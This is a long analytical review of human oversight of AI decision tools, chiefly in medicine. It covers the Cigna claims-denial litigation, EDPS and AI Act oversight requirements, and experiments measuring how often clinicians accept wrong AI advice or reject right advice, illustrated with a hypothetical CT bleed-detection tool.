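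Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system sped up payment for routine screenings, that the description of doctors rejecting claims unexamined was "incorrect", and that the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment. Patients sued in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits, although Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) notes that he let them amend those claims. He allowed three of the plaintiffs to proceed with claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in members' interests). He cited Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The two sides were still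 gathering evidence in August 2026, when Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

Cigna saved money when its doctors didn't look, whereas a hospital whose radiologists miss a bleed has an injured patient and perhaps a lawsuit. But a hospital that buys a CT tool to get through more scans per shift has a milder version of Cigna's incentive.

### Treating a recommender as automated

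The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions use personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* on 23 September 2025. The paper lists twelve common assumptions about oversight that the EDPS considers flawed.

Two of these assumptions are about the technology. The first is that a system will be used only in the conditions it was designed for, and the second is that it will hand over to a person when a case is unusual. Both may fail when a CT scan shows a kind of surgical clip that is new to the tool, and the tool returns a confident probability instead of handing the case over.

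Seven of these assumptions are about people and systems working together. Organisations assume that automation leaves human judgement unaffected, that a supervised system is not automated, and that a person and a machine do better together. They assume that overseers have the authority to decide and a workable way to override the system, and that explanations help them. They also assume that oversight can make up for a system's defects. The EDPS gives the example of Polish employment advisers, who had formal power to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups, but some of their managers discouraged or forbade them from using it.

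The last three are that overseers know what to do, can do it and have the right intentions. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff could in theory have stopped wrong debt notices to welfare recipients, but their managers set targets for the number of notices issued.

Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises the deployer to treat the system as if it operated autonomously and to apply effective human oversight to it. The EDPS says it is not interpreting the law, so its advice does not extend the SCHUFA judgment to hospitals. The advice also seems circular, because more oversight by people who already rely too much on the tool may not help.

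Leaving the radiologist's signature out of the safety calculation makes more sense as a way to plan. The hospital asks whether it could accept the tool's errors if nobody corrected them. For the hypothetical tool, that would mean 10 missed bleeds and 90 false flags per 1,000 scans, which no hospital would accept. The tool's safety therefore depends on how many of these errors radiologists correct, and the hospital ought to find out.

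### Where the blame lands

Even if a signature does little to protect the patient, the person who signs can still be blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title's term for a person who is held responsible for the failure of an automated system they barely controlled. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation rather than a person.

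One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The two pilots at the controls had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The plane's angle became so extreme that the stall warning stopped, and it sounded again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The manufacturer knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, but this aircraft still had the old ones. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Under the certification rules, the autopilot had worked correctly because it had handed over control as designed.

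The clearance terms for Scaida BrainCT-ICH, a CT tool, can have a similar effect. They require radiologists to read the full images regardless of what the tool flags, so a missed bleed always counts as the radiologist's error, even if repeated false flags and a double workload made it likely.

Elish also describes a medical case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and both the press and the lawsuits focused on the machine and its manufacturer. One difference was that the technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned. Radiologists are much more exposed to blame, because once a patient has collapsed, others can open the scan and point to the bleeding that was missed.

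Elish suggests that certification should cover how people and machines interact, as well as the machine. A hospital could apply the same idea to its investigations. Before asking why the radiologist signed, it would ask how many scans were waiting, how often the tool had been wrong that week and what the screen showed. Elish is concerned with public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and a handful of famous accidents can't show how common the pattern is. Elish also accepts that automation has made flying much safer.

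### Making the institution prove it

Green wants an institution to justify an algorithm, and show that people can oversee it, before anyone uses it. He would not abolish human oversight or ban algorithms.

Under his proposal, a public body first writes a report. The body must reject some uses however accurate the algorithm is. For the rest, it considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous, transparent tests, the algorithm may decide largely alone, and too much human involvement could make the decisions worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In the mixed cases, people decide by default, and the algorithm may help only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

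Finding blood on a scan needs little discretion, so Green's scheme might let a well-tested CT tool reorder the queue by itself. But it might exclude the tool from deciding whether to operate on a frail 90-year-old, which needs a great deal of discretion.

If people will work with an algorithm, Green wants experiments first with lay people, which are quick and cheap, and then with practitioners. Lay people would be little use for testing the CT tool because they can't read scans. In the second stage of Green's proposal, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can refuse permission. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology. A hospital has no electorate, but it could publish the report and put it to a board that includes patients.

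The most important change is Green's proposal to assume that oversight does not work until the institution shows that it does. Laux agrees where there is a workable benchmark, such as avoiding deaths and injuries, but warns that a report on whether overseers protect fairness could create an illusion of certainty, because people disagree about what is fair. The CT tool is an easier case because there is a workable benchmark for its oversight.

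Laux's own proposal starts from democratic theory. Democracies earn trust partly by building distrust into their institutions, for example through limited terms of office and independent courts, and oversight of AI could do the same. Laux notes that the people who make a decision with an AI system and those who audit it afterwards may both lack competence or have the wrong incentives, but in different ways. The reporting radiologist needs to know medicine and how to work with the tool. An auditor may need statistics more than a full medical education, and may be lenient with a provider in the hope of another contract.

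Laux writes mainly about public institutions, so the hospital measures below are only illustrations of his six principles.

| Principle | What a hospital might do |
|---|---|
| Justification | Publish why it needs the tool and how well its radiologists catch the tool's errors |
| Periodical mandates | Replace the auditor every two years |
| Collective decisions | Have several people decide whether to suspend the tool |
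| Limited competence | Keep the people who bought the tool out of the audit |
| Justiciability and accountability | Keep records that let an injured patient challenge the hospital in court |
| Transparency | Tell patients whether a radiologist reads every scan or only some |

The principles can conflict. Laux points out that an auditor who leaves after a short term takes experience with them. Distrust can also fail if everyone in the institution shares the same bias. Three auditors who all want the department to hit its targets, for example, may be no better than one. EDPS describes experiments in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending received recommendations from either an AI system designed to be fair or one that was not. They were no more inclined to follow the fair system than the other one, and tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

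### Does the word "effective" answer the objection?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight to be effective, so the Act's defenders can argue that uncritical approval would break the law. Green, who had seen the draft, argues that this wording achieves little without a standard for telling good oversight from bad. Laux thought it would go too far to read the 2021 draft as requiring empirical tests of oversight, although Laux and Ruschemeier read the final text more strictly. The European standard on oversight is still unfinished, so providers have little guidance.

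They can also reply that oversight is one safeguard among several. The Act separately requires risk management, good data, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity, and the EDPS likewise describes oversight as one of several complementary measures. The Act therefore doesn't leave everything to the overseer. But the CT tool will still miss some bleeds despite these measures, and if the radiologist misses them too, an audit will come too late to help the patient.

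Both replies depend on whether someone can show that a particular arrangement works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to do this.

An auditor with a checklist would ask whether the overseer has been told about automation bias, has had training and has a stop button. Checking this takes little effort, but a hospital could pass even if its radiologists never caught an error. Langer and colleagues add that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best available.

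The alternative is an experiment in which real overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers count the errors the overseers notice and correct. Langer and colleagues say that such an experiment needs specialists to run it, that its results may not carry over to another setting, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat it after software updates or changes of staff.

With the invented tool, a radiologist would have to read about 2,000 scans to come across 20 bleeds the tool had missed, which would take 67 hours at two minutes a scan. Researchers would instead put 20 missed bleeds and 20 false flags into a set of 200 scans, which takes under seven hours to read. If the radiologist catches 15 of the 20 missed bleeds, their true detection rate could plausibly be anything from about 51% to 91%. Testing ten radiologists would give a better estimate of the department's performance,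 but would take 67 hours of their combined time. The researchers would also have to count the correct flags that radiologists reject, because otherwise someone who rejected every flag would get full marks for spotting false ones.

Even then, the test may overstate how well radiologists catch the tool's errors. The tool misses a bleed on one scan in ten in the test but on one in a hundred in real work, so radiologists in the test soon learn to be suspicious. EDPS describes a method from security screening, called Threat Image Projection, that avoids this problem. The software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments during ordinary work and immediately tells screeners whether they caught each one. A hospital could similarly add old scans with known errors to the worklist. But each one would delay a real patient, and the practice would go against AESIA's advice to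 keep planted errors out of live use.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by running an experiment where the checklist gives no clear result. That seems the wrong trigger, because ineffective oversight can clearly pass a checklist. Cigna, for example, could easily have met the requirement "A medical director signs every denial." It would be better to require an experiment wherever patients could be seriously harmed if the overseer missed an error. The provider could test the general design with radiologists from several hospitals, which would spread the cost, and each hospital could run a smaller test under its own conditions, including a night shift.

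## Do clinicians notice when the AI is wrong?

Several research teams have run the kind of experiment that Langer and colleagues describe, in which clinicians work with an AI system and researchers count how many of its errors they catch. Clinicians often miss errors, but how often depends on the task, their experience and how the researchers count. Many clinicians also reject correct advice.

### What to count

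How often clinicians agree with an AI system does not show whether they notice its errors. The invented CT tool is right on 900 of 1,000 scans. A radiologist who agreed with it on exactly those 900 would make no mistakes. A colleague who accepted 50 of its 100 errors and rejected 50 of its correct outputs would also agree with it on 900 scans but make 100 mistakes.

To measure automation bias, researchers need cases in which they know the AI is wrong. They also need to compare how clinicians do with and without it, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) does. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients, played by a language model, whose illnesses were deliberately hard to diagnose. In 140 randomly selected consultations, an AI assistant displayed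 possible diagnoses while the doctor was still asking questions. In the other 120, the assistant produced suggestions in the background that the doctor never saw.

When the assistant displayed a wrong suggestion, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Doctors who could not see the wrong suggestion still gave a matching diagnosis in 19 of 47 consultations (40%), presumably because cases that mislead an AI system often mislead doctors too. Automation bias can therefore explain only the difference between these two rates. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, that difference was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8), so it could be due to chance.

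Many experiments compare wrong advice with correct advice instead of with no advice, which can make the harm look larger than it is. Suppose radiologists read 70% of difficult scans correctly by themselves, 85% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. Wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but the gap between correct and wrong advice is 25 points.

Researchers can also record a clinician's answer before and after showing them the AI's output. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini use this method in *Calibrating Reliance* and write each case as three digits, for the first answer, the AI's output and the final answer, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. When only one of the first two is right, there are four possible results.

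| Code | First reading | AI output | Final reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Misuse: the clinician gives up a right answer |
| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | The clinician resists wrong advice |
| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Disuse: the clinician keeps a wrong answer |
| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | The clinician accepts right advice |

With the CT tool, a radiologist who overlooks a thin bleed and then dismisses the flag that marks it is an example of disuse.

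The result depends heavily on the choice of denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this estimate because a common kind of DNA test requires at least 25% tumour cells, and a sample with fewer can give a falsely negative result. The experts estimated alone and then, after a two-week break, with predictions from a working AI system. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone was wrong after seeing an incorrect AI prediction. They report this as an automation bias rate of about 7%.

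That rate looks low because the 560 estimates include all those for which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. By this method, a radiologist who accepted every one of the invented CT tool's errors would have a rate of at most 10%, because the tool is wrong on only 10% of scans. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers looked only at cases with deliberately discordant AI output and found automation bias in 36.1% of them.

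Some of the 7% may also be ordinary inconsistency. Experts' estimates of tumour cells vary widely, so some of the 28 would probably have changed their answers after two weeks even without AI. No group did the task twice without AI, so Rosbach and colleagues could not subtract those changes.

Forcing physicians to choose an answer can also make them appear over-reliant on AI. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians ranked the answers of three AI models to 315 medical cases, and a wrong answer in first place counted as over-reliance. The physicians had to put one answer first, so if all three models were wrong, the case would count as over-reliance however sceptical the physician was.

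### Accepting wrong advice

In a 2012 systematic review, long before language models reached hospitals, Goddard and colleagues proposed counting right answers that turn wrong after advice. Rosbach and colleagues report that the studies in that review found such changes at rates of 6% to 11%. They also cite a pooled result from this early research showing that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, which they credit to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera. If doctors got 20 cases in 100 wrong without advice, they would get about 25 wrong with wrong advice.

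Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in 2023. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists in the study rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding is. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

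Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The share fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. These figures may overstate the harm relative to reading without AI, because they compare wrong suggestions with correct ones. Even so, inexperienced radiologists misjudged about four out of five mammograms when the suggestion was wrong, so most of them were almost certainly following the suggestions.

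Language models give advice in prose and can offer reasons, so a doctor has more to check. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested such advice on 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could use ordinary reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which they were free to ignore.

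The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, they deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported or opposed each one, for their final choice and for up to three next steps. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

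| | Unaltered advice | Flawed advice | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These results are from the preprint of the trial, which *NEJM AI* published in 2026. Scores also varied more among physicians who received flawed advice, with a standard deviation of 30.5 points compared with 19.7, which would fit with only some cases going badly wrong.

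The average probably understates the loss on cases with flawed advice, because half the recommendations in the flawed-advice group contained no inserted error. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been even greater.

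But the trial had no group that worked without AI, so part of the 14-point difference may reflect help that the flawed-advice group didn't get, rather than harm from the flawed advice. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial also can't show whether it made physicians less vulnerable.

People also follow wrong advice from other people. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about as much with either label. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to an adviser when the case is uncertain. This fits the objection by Alberdi and colleagues that the usual vocabulary assumes the wrong cause.

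### Missing what the AI missed

The experiments on wrong advice mainly concern errors of commission. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues studied errors of omission with ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted mammograms with and without AI while a device tracked their eyes. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that the test set had 60 mammograms, including 14 AI false negatives and 14 AI false positives.

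For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% (about ten cancers) when they worked alone and 39% (five or six) when they used the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers looked at these images less often and for less time with the AI. They seem to have searched less thoroughly, so a warning to think harder about the AI's suggestions might not have helped much.

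Unlike the study by Dratsch and colleagues, this comparison includes unaided readings, so the drop from 71% to 39% is a better estimate of harm. If radiologists who read CT scans were affected as strongly, which nobody has shown, they would find about four of the ten bleeds that the invented tool missed, instead of seven. The tool would then have to help them find at least three more of the other 90 bleeds to make up for the loss.

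### Rejecting right advice

Researchers who give clinicians wrong AI advice to see whether they accept it usually learn little about whether clinicians also reject correct advice. Cabitza and colleagues looked for both errors by combining six studies from 2021 to 2025, with more than 300 medical professionals. The participants looked for knee injuries on MRI scans and spinal fractures on X-rays, interpreted heart tracings, and assessed bleeding risk, inflammation and ulcerative colitis in endoscopy images. They gave a first diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final diagnosis. In five of the studies, the AI was right about 80% of the time.

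When the AI's advice contradicted their first answer, the participants kept that answer in 72% of cases and changed it in 28%. Cabitza and colleagues then asked how often each choice was a mistake. Their measure of automation bias compares the odds of giving up a right answer with the odds of keeping it:

log [ (N₁₀₀ ÷ (N − N₁₀₀)) / (N₁₀₁ ÷ (N − N₁₀₁)) ]

Here N is the total number of cases and N₁₀₀ is the number with the code 100 in the table above. Replacing N₁₀₀ with N₀₁₀ and N₁₀₁ with N₀₁₁ gives a measure of what they call self-anchoring bias, the tendency to keep a wrong first answer despite correct advice. On both scales, a positive value means the mistake was more common than the right choice.

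The paper's table gives pooled values of −1.5 for automation bias and 0.7 for self-anchoring bias, but its text gives −1.83 and 0.56. These values roughly correspond to participants giving up a right answer in 15% to 20% of the cases where the AI wrongly contradicted it, and keeping a wrong answer in a little over 60% of the cases where the AI rightly contradicted it.

Cabitza and colleagues call the automation bias negligible and conclude that disuse is the bigger problem. "Negligible" is too generous, because zero on their scale would mean that people gave up half of their right answers under wrong advice, so a score well below zero can still include many harmful changes. Their conclusion about disuse is better supported, at least in terms of the number of errors. They also call disuse the more "consequential" problem, but they did not measure how any of the errors would have affected patients.

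The same figures suggest that the participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent, because they changed their answers about twice as often when the AI was right. But a person whose first answer is wrong may be less sure of it, and so more willing to change it for any reason.

The six studies' results differed widely. Twelve radiologists reading knee scans changed their answer in only 13% of disagreements with the AI, and their odds of keeping a wrong answer were about six times their odds of correcting it. Seven orthopaedic specialists looking for spinal fractures changed their answer in 44% of disagreements, and corrected wrong answers more often than they kept them. The spinal study's result comes from only 84 readings, since each specialist saw 12 X-rays.

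Cabitza and colleagues also propose a single score, "appropriate reliance", which is the share of cases in which people use the advice well. The pooled score was 28%, which they class as poor. But when the participant and the AI are both right from the start, the case counts as a success only if the participant becomes more confident. A case in which a radiologist is already certain and right, and the AI agrees, therefore doesn't count. This means the score doesn't show that participants handled 72% of cases badly. Their diagnoses improved on average, by 2 percentage points according to the abstract and 3.5 according to the results.

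The design of these studies may also have encouraged people to reject advice, because someone who has just written down an answer may be reluctant to abandon it. The doctors in the Madrid simulation saw suggestions throughout the consultation, and they followed right ones far more readily than the people in those studies did. When the assistant displayed a right suggestion, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 73 of 89 consultations, or 82%. When the suggestion was not displayed, their first diagnosis matched it in 47 of 73, or 64%. Displaying a suggestion raised the match by about 18 percentage points when it was right and, on the unadjusted figures, by about 16 when it was wrong. The numbers are too small to show that the two effects are equal, but there is no sign in them that the doctors could tell which suggestions to trust.

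In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathology experts moved to the AI's side of the 25% line in 67 of the 560 assisted estimates. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and made a new one in 38. Yet their average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. A laboratory manager who looked only at average error would approve of the system, although moving across the 25% line harmed the decision about DNA testing more often than it helped.

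A radiologist as stubborn as the knee-scan readers would dismiss most of the CT tool's flags for bleeds they had missed, and the hospital would lose much of the benefit it paid for.

### Experience, time pressure and the effort of checking

Experience helps clinicians resist wrong advice, but how much it helps varies widely. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents read 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. The ten early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. In the cancer cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The ten advanced residents scored 90.7% when the estimate was right and 89.3% when it was wrong.

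This is much better than the very experienced radiologists managed in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, possibly because the residents could compare the AI's number with a written description of the findings, whereas the radiologists had to judge images. The wrong estimates were also far off, typically by about 41 percentage points. Advanced residents gave these estimates a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5. Early-stage residents gave them 3, compared with 4 for the correct estimates, so many of them seem to have had some doubts but followed the AI anyway.

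The more experienced pathology experts relied less on the AI. Their reliance, measured from 0 to 1, fell by 0.06 with each of four experience categories, which ranged from under five years to over 15. But the breast-screening readers were highly experienced and still found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed.

**Time pressure** made the pathology experts' mistakes larger but not more frequent. The experts made half of their estimates against a ten-second countdown, and in each half, 19 of 280 assisted estimates went from right to wrong. Those estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The experts also gave the AI's prediction almost as much weight as their own earlier estimate when time was short (0.48 against 0.50), and less when it was not (0.41 against 0.57). With only 19 cases in each half, the experiment could easily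 have missed a moderate rise in frequency. A ten-second countdown also does not reproduce hours of pressure from a long queue.

**Case difficulty** affects how much AI advice helps, because clinicians have most to gain where they do worst alone. In the Madrid simulation, doctors could list up to three diagnoses per consultation. In the hardest quarter of cases, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the list included the right diagnosis by 43.9 percentage points. In the easiest quarter, it lowered that share by 7.7 points. Doctors were usually right on easy cases already, so the assistant had more chances to mislead them than to help.

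These figures probably exaggerate the contrast. Cusacovich and colleagues measured each case's difficulty by how often the unaided doctors failed on it. If those doctors did badly on a case through bad luck, it would count as hard, and the AI-assisted doctors would look better on it even if the assistant had no effect. The researchers treat the result as a hypothesis.

**The effort of checking** may explain much of the variation between tasks. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to verify. This is a reason to worry more about the CT tool's missed bleeds than its false flags. A radiologist can check a flag by looking at one bright spot, but has to search the whole brain to confirm that an unflagged scan is normal.

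Checking also requires attention. Lyell and colleagues note that people who verify less, for example by not opening a drug reference, follow more wrong advice. They also describe a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people open the information that contradicts the computer and still make the error. A hospital may be able to tell from its logs that a radiologist opened every image and scrolled to the end, but not whether the radiologist was looking for blood. Showing physicians the AI's reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem either. Yan and colleagues found that physicians still over-relied on a model's wrong answers when they could inspect its reasoning.

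### From the experiment to the hospital

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. In the main part of the study by Dratsch and colleagues, the AI gave wrong suggestions for 30% of the mammograms. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians in the flawed-advice group received advice with deliberate errors in half their cases.

A high error rate increases the total harm, but it may also make people more careful, as may a hospital's own test of its radiologists. Lyell and colleagues point out that more accurate automation is known to increase automation bias, because people have less reason to check. If clinicians accept 40% of the errors of a system that is wrong in 30% of cases, they will accept a wrong output in 12% of cases. If they accept 80% of the errors of a system that is wrong in 2% of cases, they will accept a wrong output in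 only 1.6% of cases. The second system is safer overall, but its users catch a smaller share of its errors. A hospital therefore can't use the experiments to predict what share of its own tool's errors its radiologists will catch, which could be higher or lower than in the experiments.

The samples were also small. Apart from the endoscopy studies that Cabitza and colleagues included, no experiment with a known number of participants had more than 44. Many participants worked with a simulated AI, and none could harm a patient by being careless. In the Madrid study, the doctors could not look anything up or ask a colleague, as they might in a real clinic. One of that study's three researchers works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

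Evidence from real clinics is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which some physicians had help from a chatbot called PreA. The researchers tested whether a classifier could tell these physicians' notes from those of physicians without the chatbot, and it did little better than chance. They call this compelling evidence that the physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. The result is somewhat reassuring about wholesale copying, but the test would probably miss a physician who accepted three wrong diagnoses in a hundred.

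*Black Box Warning* cites an older study of heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

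## What reduces uncritical acceptance

A remedy for uncritical acceptance should help clinicians reject wrong advice without making them reject right advice. The hypothetical CT tool is right on 900 of 1,000 scans. Suppose a remedy helps radiologists catch 20 more of the tool's 100 errors but also makes them reject 3% of its correct outputs. The remedy would then prevent 20 mistakes and cause 27 new ones. A hospital might still use it if the 20 included most of the tool's 10 missed bleeds and the 27 caused only short delays. To decide, the hospital would need both numbers, and few experiments on remedies report both.

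### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

Regulators have called for AI systems to explain their predictions, hoping that clinicians will notice when a prediction rests on bad reasons. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. Hospital clinicians in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the AI models.

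The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the other results.

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Deliberately biased AI | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Explanations reduced that loss by about two points, a difference that could be due to chance. Two thirds of the participants had not known that AI could be systematically biased against certain groups of patients, so many had no particular reason to check the explanations for signs of bias.

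Those explanations were visual, and the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result with 35 neurosurgeons who read brain MRI scans. The AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the image areas that influenced the prediction raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

The way a language model explains its answer seems to affect doctors' accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning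 raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with working without AI. The other two formats gave no significant gain.

The figures from Spitzer and colleagues support their conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify the model's errors, but only in comparison with the list. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice in 80.0% of cases with the list, 30.4% with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain diagnosis, which had almost no explanation. They followed right advice slightly more often with the reasoning than with the plain diagnosis.

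Part of the gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. The step-by-step format's advantage remained after adjusting for this, but disappeared in an analysis of only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. The step-by-step format gave only four wrong diagnoses in the 20 cases, so the figures on resisting errors depend heavily on those four.

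The list may have done badly because five plausible diagnoses look complete, so a radiologist who sees them may stop looking for a sixth.

Citations, another form of explanation, can help or harm. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone and then with CORA, an AI system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians also judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer. With CORA, the accuracy of their answers rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

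When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians adopted its answer in 76.9% of cases if they thought a citation supported it, and in 34.0% if they did not. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 92.0% of cases if they thought no citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 34.8% (8 of 23) if they thought one did. The researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, so some physicians may have judged a source supportive because they already believed the answer. Trusting supported answers was still a reasonable habit, because CORA was right far more often when its citations supported its answer.

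*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, that help explain these results. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. An outline around a bright spot on a CT scan meets that condition, because the radiologist can look at the spot and judge whether it is blood or calcium. A written explanation such as "shows features consistent with acute haemorrhage" can only make the finding more persuasive, because it gives the radiologist nothing to check. Neither kind of explanation helps much with a missed bleed, since the tool can't outline a bleed it didn't detect.

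*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, found that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations as well as right ones. Experience may offer some protection. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments in which explanations from language models increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better.

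### Warnings about particular cases

A general warning that AI makes mistakes does not indicate which answers a clinician should check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a more specific warning and comes from the same team as the trial of flawed ChatGPT advice in the previous section. In this later study, 72 physicians with AI training judged six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations.

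One randomly chosen group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The researchers averaged ratings from three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

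The trial's abstract gives one score for all six cases, so it doesn't show how the cues affected wrong and correct advice separately. If the cues made no difference on the three cases with correct advice, scores on the three with wrong advice must have risen by about 15 points. If the cues made physicians doubt correct advice and lowered their scores on those cases by five points, scores on the other three must have risen by about 20. The average would be the same, but a hospital where the AI is usually right would much prefer the first outcome.

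In the team's earlier trial, flawed advice in half the cases lowered scores by 14 points, so the cues may have recovered about half of such a loss. The comparison is rough because the trials used different models and physicians.

Besides reminding physicians to think, the traffic light also gave them the opinions of three more AI systems. Those systems had a fairly easy task, because people had inserted the errors and other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. Real errors may be harder to detect. If four CT tools had all learned from similar scans, they might all miss the same thin bleed, and a green light would then make the radiologist more confident in a wrong result.

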